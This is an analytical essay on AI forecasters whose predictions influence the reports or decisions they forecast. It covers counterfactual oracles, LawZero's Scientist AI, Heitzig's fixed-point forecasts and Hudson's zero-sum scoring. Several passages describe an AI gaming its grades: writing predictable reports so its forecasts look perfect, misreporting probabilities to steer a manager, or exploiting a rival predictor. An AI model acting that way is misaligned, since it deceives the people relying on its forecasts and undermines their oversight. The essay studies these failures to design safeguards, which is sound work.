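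Zheng and colleagues' comparison could be extended to the factory report's recommendation. A company would have the model write several hundred reports without a forecast to measure how often it recommends closure. In other sessions, the company would insert a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 before the model starts writing. Because the company sets the forecast, the shares of reports recommending closure in these two groups estimate f(0.1) and f(0.9). If a were 0.2, the shares would differ by 16 percentage points. With 400 reports in each group, that difference would be more than four times its standard error.

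An inserted forecast would affect the model exactly as if the model had sampled it, since the tokens are identical. If the model gives less weight to a number it was unlikely to choose, that is also part of its response function. The company would have to keep any reasoning before the number the same in every session, because an argument for closure could change the report regardless of the forecast.

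### Whether there was a fact to match

The separate-session experiments count against the strongest reading of "prediction collapses into choice", which is that no fact exists for a forecast to match until the author has written the report. When Binder and colleagues checked short answers, they had the model always write its most likely token, so the prompt and model determined each answer before anyone asked for a forecast. GPT-4o could predict some of Llama's answers, and a separate predictor could often tell how long an answer would be, which would have been very unlikely if nothing about the answers had been settled beforehand.

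When a language model samples tokens at random, the recommendation in Friday's report may not be determined in advance. But the model, its settings and the prompt still determine the probability of each recommendation. Anyone could estimate that probability on Monday by running the model many times, and use the estimate to check a forecast of 0.7.

A model's text can be predictable even if the model has no plan for it. The Qwen models often rhymed correctly without preparing the line for the rhyme, and an author's recommendation can likewise be predictable before the author has considered it. Failing to find a plan inside a model is therefore weak evidence that its text is unpredictable. A plan also doesn't guarantee the outcome, as DiffusionGemma's change from 9 to 8 illustrates.

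The bold reading is still partly true when the model can see its forecast as it writes. Suppose GPT-4 would write 150 words without forecasting, and a is 0.78. A forecast of 50 words would lead to an answer of 72, and a forecast of 250 to one of 228, so the answer's length depends on the forecast. But each forecast would lead to a definite length, and only a forecast of 150 would come true. GPT-4 can't find that number by checking how well its past answers matched the forecasts written above them. It has to estimate how much it would write in a session without a forecast.

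## Designs meant to predict without choosing

An author that reads its own forecast has to estimate what it would have written without one. This estimate is a counterfactual forecast, a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the forecast or it had no effect. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a "counterfactual oracle" that gives only forecasts of this kind. It can only answer questions, and it chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it.

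*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a system that occasionally erases an oracle's answer before users see it, so that the oracle predicts a future in which nobody reads its answer. Suppose a company erases one forecast in fifty before the consultant sees it, and grades the oracle only on the erased ones. The consultant recommends closure 30% of the time when he has seen no forecast, so the oracle gets the best expected score by answering 0.3. Another number might change what he writes, but only when the company doesn't grade the forecast. Since the oracle can't tell in advance which forecasts the company will erase, it answers 0.3 every time.

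Erasing real answers is wasteful, and a company that asks for one forecast a week would grade only about one a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* therefore describes a variant in which erasures happen only in a "planning world", a model that the oracle uses to work out its answer. This avoids withholding real answers, but their accuracy depends on how well the model represents a world without them.

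A counterfactual forecast can also be wrong about what happens next. In the earlier example, the consultant who reads a forecast of 0.3 recommends closure with probability 0.35. Heitzig objects that once someone has asked a question and read the answer, the assumption that they never learn it is false, so the answer describes a situation that no longer holds. This matters less when the manager asks how likely the plant is to run out of cash, because she wants to know what will happen if she does nothing, and she hopes to prove the forecast wrong. But if she wants to prepare for what Friday's report will recommend, she needs a forecast that allows for the consultant having read it.

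### Erasing a report that is also the answer

Erasure can still work when the system writes the report, as long as the forecast is a separate number. The company deletes Monday's number from everything the system can read on Friday, then compares that number with the finished report. Researchers do much the same when they have a language model forecast in one session and write in another.

Deleting the number prevents the forecast from influencing the report, but the two can still have a common cause. If the company also trains the Friday writer to improve Monday's grades, the system could learn to recommend closure in every report and forecast 1 every Monday. It would then have a perfect record because its reports had become easy to predict, even though no forecast had influenced a report. To avoid this, the company has to prevent the grades from influencing how the system writes reports.

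Erasure fails altogether if the system's answer is the report. A manager might ask "What will Friday's report say?" and file the answer as the report. If the company erases that answer, there is no report to compare it with. The company could count the missing report as a blank page, but then the only correct forecast would be a blank page, and the manager would receive one in the forty-nine weeks out of fifty when the company doesn't erase the answer.

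Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. The limit doesn't help much here, because one bit is enough to choose between closing the plant and keeping it open. If the company drafts sixteen reports and lets the oracle pick one, the oracle can make that choice with four bits.

The usual fix is to ask the system to predict the report that a particular person, such as a consultant, would have written. Whenever the company erases the system's answer, it pays the consultant to write the report instead and grades the system on how much probability it gave to his text. The system again has a text to predict, and its answer can't influence that text because the consultant writes only when the answer has been erased.

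The manager would then be using a forecast of someone else's document as her report, and whoever names the substitute author can strongly influence what it recommends. If the consultant would recommend closure 30% of the time and the finance director 80% of the time, naming the director instead of the consultant raises the probability that the report recommends closure by 50 percentage points. The question also has to specify how long the substitute has, which files he can see and what he thinks the report is for. Forecasts for all these versions could be equally accurate, so the company could not use accuracy to choose among them.

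The substitute may not be independent of the system either. A consultant today might ask an AI for a first draft, perhaps the same AI that is forecasting what he would write. The company can specify a consultant who works without AI, but it must then occasionally hire one to grade the forecasts against his work. It also gives up whatever the system could have done better than the consultant.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

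The central component of the Scientist AI, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. If a consultant wrote that a plant should close, the training data record that he wrote this, when and where, but leave open whether he was right. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements enter the data as facts. The Predictor should therefore be able to distinguish what a report will state from what is true.

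Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to learn from a fixed set of such records and never be rewarded for the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on the results of its forecasts, as well as less obvious feedback, such as keeping whichever version made the most accurate live forecasts. A Predictor trained this way can't improve its score by making Friday's report more predictable, so training doesn't push it towards low-entropy reports as it would push an author graded on its own forecasts.

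The rule applies to each training run separately. If LawZero observes what happened after a forecast, it may add the outcome to the data for the next run. If one Predictor's forecasts had led to a series of reports recommending closure, the next Predictor would learn that such reports usually recommend closure. The records would name the system as the reports' author, so the new Predictor needn't mistake them for a consultant's work. But a habit could still carry over between runs without being rewarded in either one.

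During training, the Predictor also has to answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues ask roughly how likely an event would be if the system answered q, even though it may answer something else. Bengio and colleagues consider the deployed forecast an intervention, so the Predictor mustn't treat it as evidence about the past. To teach this, they suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the data.

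Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that how to make these answers accurate is an open problem. Heitzig notes that one reason is that people can observe the outcome only for the forecast that someone actually issues. This is less of an obstacle when the author is software, because the company can insert different forecasts into separate sessions.

Before the system releases a forecast, it should check that the Predictor would still agree with the forecast after its release. Bengio and colleagues write this condition as

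q = Q(y | x, do(deployed forecast = q)).

Here y is the statement "Friday's report recommends closure", x is the background information, and Q is the Predictor's probability. For the consultant who reads the forecast, only 0.4 meets the condition. For the contrary author, no forecast meets it, so the design allows the one that comes closest, which is 0.5. The author is then certain to recommend keeping the plant open, so the forecast is off by 50 percentage points.

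Now suppose the system writes the report by sampling from its own deployed forecast, so that it recommends closure with probability q. A good Predictor takes this into account, so the right-hand side equals q and every value of q meets the condition. The same is true for forecasts of the full text, where even a forecast that assigns probability 1 to a blank page meets the condition.

Bengio and colleagues analyse a simple example in which the condition rules out little. A marker moves one step left or right along a line at each moment. If the system's forecast probability of a step right is between one quarter and three quarters, the marker steps right with that probability, so every forecast in that range is consistent. Left and right are interchangeable here, so if a Predictor without a stake in the outcome leans right when the marker is three steps right of zero, it must lean left by the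 same amount when the marker is three steps left of zero. At zero it must forecast exactly 0.5. Such a Predictor therefore can't steer the marker towards a point two steps right of zero from every position, although it could still steer the marker towards zero.

This protection depends on the symmetry between left and right. Closing a plant and keeping it open aren't symmetric, because the accounts, the workers' contracts and forty past reports bear on them differently. The argument therefore probably does little to limit how far the Predictor favors one recommendation over the other.

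### The program that picks a forecast

A surrounding program, called the Scaffold, chooses which consistent forecast to release, so the Predictor doesn't have to. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to use explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest another rule, which is to choose the consistent forecast that is least committal about the future. The table shows how some of these rules apply to a report the system writes from its own forecast.

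| Rule for choosing the forecast | Forecast of closure that it selects |
|---|---|
| Smallest gap between the forecast and the Predictor's answer after release | None, because the gap is always zero |
| Best calibration on the training data | None, because this measures the Predictor and doesn't depend on q |
| Lowest predicted probability of harm | 0 or 1, depending on which recommendation looks less harmful |
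| Least commitment about the future | 0.5, if this means the most spread-out distribution |

Suppose the designers define harm as a serious injury at the plant within a year. The Predictor puts this at 2% if the report recommends closure and 5% if it recommends keeping the plant open. If the Scaffold releases q, the probability of an injury is

0.02q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 − 0.03q,

which is lowest at q = 1, so the report will recommend closure. If the designers had defined harm as a family losing its home, the figures might point the other way and the same rule would keep the plant open. Any difference between the two probabilities, however small, moves q all the way to 0 or 1.

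The rule of least commitment leaves the recommendation to a coin toss. If the rule were applied to the full text, every possible string of words would be equally likely, and the report would almost certainly be gibberish. An accuracy score has the opposite problem, because it pushes an author towards boilerplate.

The Scaffold also checks whether releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm compared with staying silent. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps will work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option, and they say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. The factory report may be such a case. If repairs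 at the plant have to wait for the report, the probability of an injury might be 6% when no report arrives. Both recommendations would then look safer than silence, so the check would allow either.

A program that uses such rules to decide what the report recommends is choosing. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't, and LawZero wants any such agency to be in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code" so that people can inspect the choice. A manager can read a rule that selects the recommendation with fewer predicted injuries, disagree with it and change it before Friday, which she couldn't do with a preference hidden in a network's parameters.

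This is a good argument for the recommendation, but a weaker one for the rest of the report. Nobody can write a rule that identifies the best eight-thousand-word text, so something has to propose drafts. Fornasiere and colleagues include a generator that produces hypotheses and explanations for the Predictor to check. They don't require it to be neutral, because the Predictor is meant to catch misleading arguments. But thousands of different reports could be accurate and harmless, and the Predictor's check would give no grounds for rejecting any of them, so the generator would largely determine which one the manager reads.

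The Predictor's errors can also still affect the choice after the rule has been audited. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that can seriously harm a hundred users only if the Predictor misjudges a hundred turns of conversation with each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all ten thousand would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration. But a single error can reverse a close choice between two recommendations. If the true probabilities of an injury are 2.0% and 2.1%, overestimating the lower one by 0.2 percentage points is enough.

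Heitzig worries more generally that a capable system could learn to exploit any discretion in the rule for choosing among consistent forecasts. He presents his own design as a complement to LawZero's and as a way for the Scaffold to break ties without discretion.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

In Heitzig's design, the oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Let C be the set it announces, and let f(C) be the probability of the event after that announcement. Declining to answer counts as announcing the empty set, ∅, so f(∅) is the probability of the event without a forecast.

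People who hear that the probability is somewhere in C may settle on a smaller set within it and act on that. Heitzig requires that the resulting probability is still in C whichever smaller set they choose, and that C contains no other values:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The empty set is a subset of every set, so any C that meets this requirement contains f(∅). Usually several sets meet it. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them is contained in all the others, and Heitzig proposes that the oracle report this one, the least fixed point. To find it, the oracle starts with f(∅), adds the probability that would follow from announcing each set it can form from the values found so far, and repeats until it finds nothing new. In some cases this procedure only approaches the answer as the number of steps grows.

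In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, and without a forecast the probability is 0.4. The least fixed point includes 0.1 and some values between 0.1 and 0.4, but not 0.8 or 0.9, because repeated corrections starting from 0.4 lead down to 0.1. Heitzig therefore also defines an even-handed variant, the smallest suitable set that contains f(∅) and every single forecast that would come true. In the example, it runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

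He doesn't apply the method to a forecaster that writes the document itself. The calculation below uses his definitions, but its results aren't in his paper. Suppose the author recommends closure 70% of the time when it has no forecast on file, so f(∅) = 0.7. With any forecast p on file, it recommends closure with probability p, so f({p}) = p.

The construction starts with {0.7}, whose only subsets are the empty set and {0.7}. Declining to answer leads to 0.7, and so does announcing 0.7. Neither adds a new number, so the least fixed point is {0.7}. How the author would react to a wider set doesn't matter, because the construction never reaches one.

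The even-handed variant has to include every forecast that would come true. For this author, every number from 0 to 1 would, so the oracle reports the whole interval. This report is correct but gives the manager no information, and something else still has to determine what the author writes after reading it.

The least fixed point is the forecast a counterfactual oracle would give. The consultant's counterfactual forecast of 0.3 became slightly wrong once he read it, but here the forecast of 0.7 remains correct because the author follows it. Heitzig's objection that counterfactual forecasts describe the wrong world therefore doesn't apply to this author, and the author's forecast doesn't change the probability of closure.

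This result depends on the author following its forecast exactly. Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. He assumes that the response to single forecasts is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that announcing a range never leads to a probability outside the range of responses to the numbers in it. The least fixed point then runs from f(∅) to the number reached by starting at f(∅) and repeatedly correcting the forecast. The table applies this to several authors.

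| Response to a single forecast p | Probability without a forecast | Least fixed point | Even-handed variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p (the consultant) | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| p | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.005 + 0.98p | 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.7 |
| 0.01 + 0.98p | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.015 + 0.98p | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.7 to 0.75 |

The last three authors respond almost exactly like the one that follows its forecast, and telling them apart would take thousands of reports. Yet the least fixed point is a single number for one of them and covers 45 percentage points for another. An oracle that slightly misjudges how the author responds will give a very different answer, even though the rule leaves it no choice.

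A worse problem arises when declining to answer means that no document exists. If the system's only output is the report, f(∅) is the probability that a missing report recommends closure. One could set this to zero, since a missing report recommends nothing, but then the system's recommendation would depend on which question the manager asked. If the manager asks for the probability that the report recommends closure, the least fixed point is {0}, and the system writes a report in favour of keeping the plant open. If the manager asks for the probability that the report recommends keeping the plant open, the least fixed point is again {0}, and the system recommends closure.

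Heitzig designed the rule to favour neither high nor low probabilities, so the wording of the question shouldn't matter. It matters here because "the report doesn't recommend closure" is true both if the report recommends keeping the plant open and if there is no report. Treating "no report" as a third outcome removes the inconsistency. Heitzig's method extends to questions with more than two outcomes, and the least fixed point then gives "no report" a probability of 1. The system can make this forecast come true by writing nothing, and the counterfactual oracle would predict the same blank page.

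The company could replace f(∅) with its own starting point, such as last year's report or the consultant's likely draft. If the system follows its forecasts exactly, the least fixed point is then that starting point, so the rule involves no discretion only because the company has already chosen the report.

### Predictors that compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studies a manager who makes the decision herself and uses forecasts to compare her options. The predictor could still mislead her. Suppose, to adapt an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, that her company has a 50% chance of making a profit next year if she closes a plant and a 25% chance if she keeps it open. If the predictor reports both probabilities honestly, she closes the plant, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.69. If it instead reports only a 20% chance of profit after closure, she keeps the plant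 open, and its expected loss is 0.56 because that outcome is easier to forecast. The false 20% is never tested because the plant stays open.

Hudson's remedy is to use two or more predictors and to grade each on how much more accurate it is than the others. If two predictors are equally accurate, both score zero, whatever the manager does. A predictor no longer gains by steering her towards an easily predictable outcome, since that helps both equally.

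The competition also makes it risky for both predictors to give the same false forecast. Suppose both report a 20% chance of profit after closure, so the manager keeps the plant open and both score zero. If one of them switches to the honest 50%, she closes the plant, because she uses the most favourable forecast for each option. The honest predictor then has an expected loss of 0.69 against the other's 0.92, so it wins by about 0.22. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts, the manager chooses the option that is best for her. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can work. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

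The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that took account of how each forecast influenced the decision. Models trained only for accuracy became very accurate about whichever action the simulated manager took, but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the manager's decisions stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all the actions and the quality of the decisions both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and one version did so faster than training in which forecasts had no influence on the decision.

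The method fails if the predictors forecast Friday's report and one of them writes it. Suppose the author expects its rival to forecast a 0.7 probability of closure. The author can reduce its own loss to zero either by forecasting 1 and recommending closure, which gives its rival a loss of 0.36, or by forecasting 0 and recommending that the plant stay open, which gives its rival a loss of 1.20. The author therefore gains more than three times as much by writing the report to which its rival gave the lower probability.

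If the rival anticipates this, its best forecast is 0.5, and the author's best strategy is to choose its recommendation by tossing a coin. The author then wins by 0.69 every week with a recommendation that doesn't depend on the factory at all. If the predictors forecast the full text, the author also gains from unexpected wording, because the score rewards it for surprising its rival. An ordinary accuracy score would instead encourage the author to write boilerplate.

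This doesn't contradict Hudson's proof, because the author knows what it is about to write and its rival can't. If the rival is a copy of the author with the same information, both give every report the same probability and their scores always cancel. The author then gains nothing by writing boilerplate or surprising text, but the score also gives it no guidance about what to write.

Competition is more useful if the predictors forecast what would follow from each recommendation. They could compete to forecast the company's costs with the plant closed and with it open. The manager would then choose, and a system would write the report to match. But each option has to be specific enough that the forecast can't influence what is left undecided. In Hudson's example, a diner chooses between restaurants without saying what she would order, so a forecast can still influence her choice of meal.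 Similarly, many different reports could recommend closure, and one might reassure the workers while another might provoke a strike.

Hudson shows that the manager can search a very large set of options by repeatedly dividing it in half and asking for forecasts about each half. For a report of eight thousand words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand, this would take about 106,000 comparisons. He also describes a shortcut, in which one predictor forecasts the option she will choose and she compares it with all the others together. If the options are complete texts, this predictor has to write out the report to forecast her choice. The comparison could still reveal that a better text exists, but only if the competing predictors can foresee the effects of reports that nobody has written.
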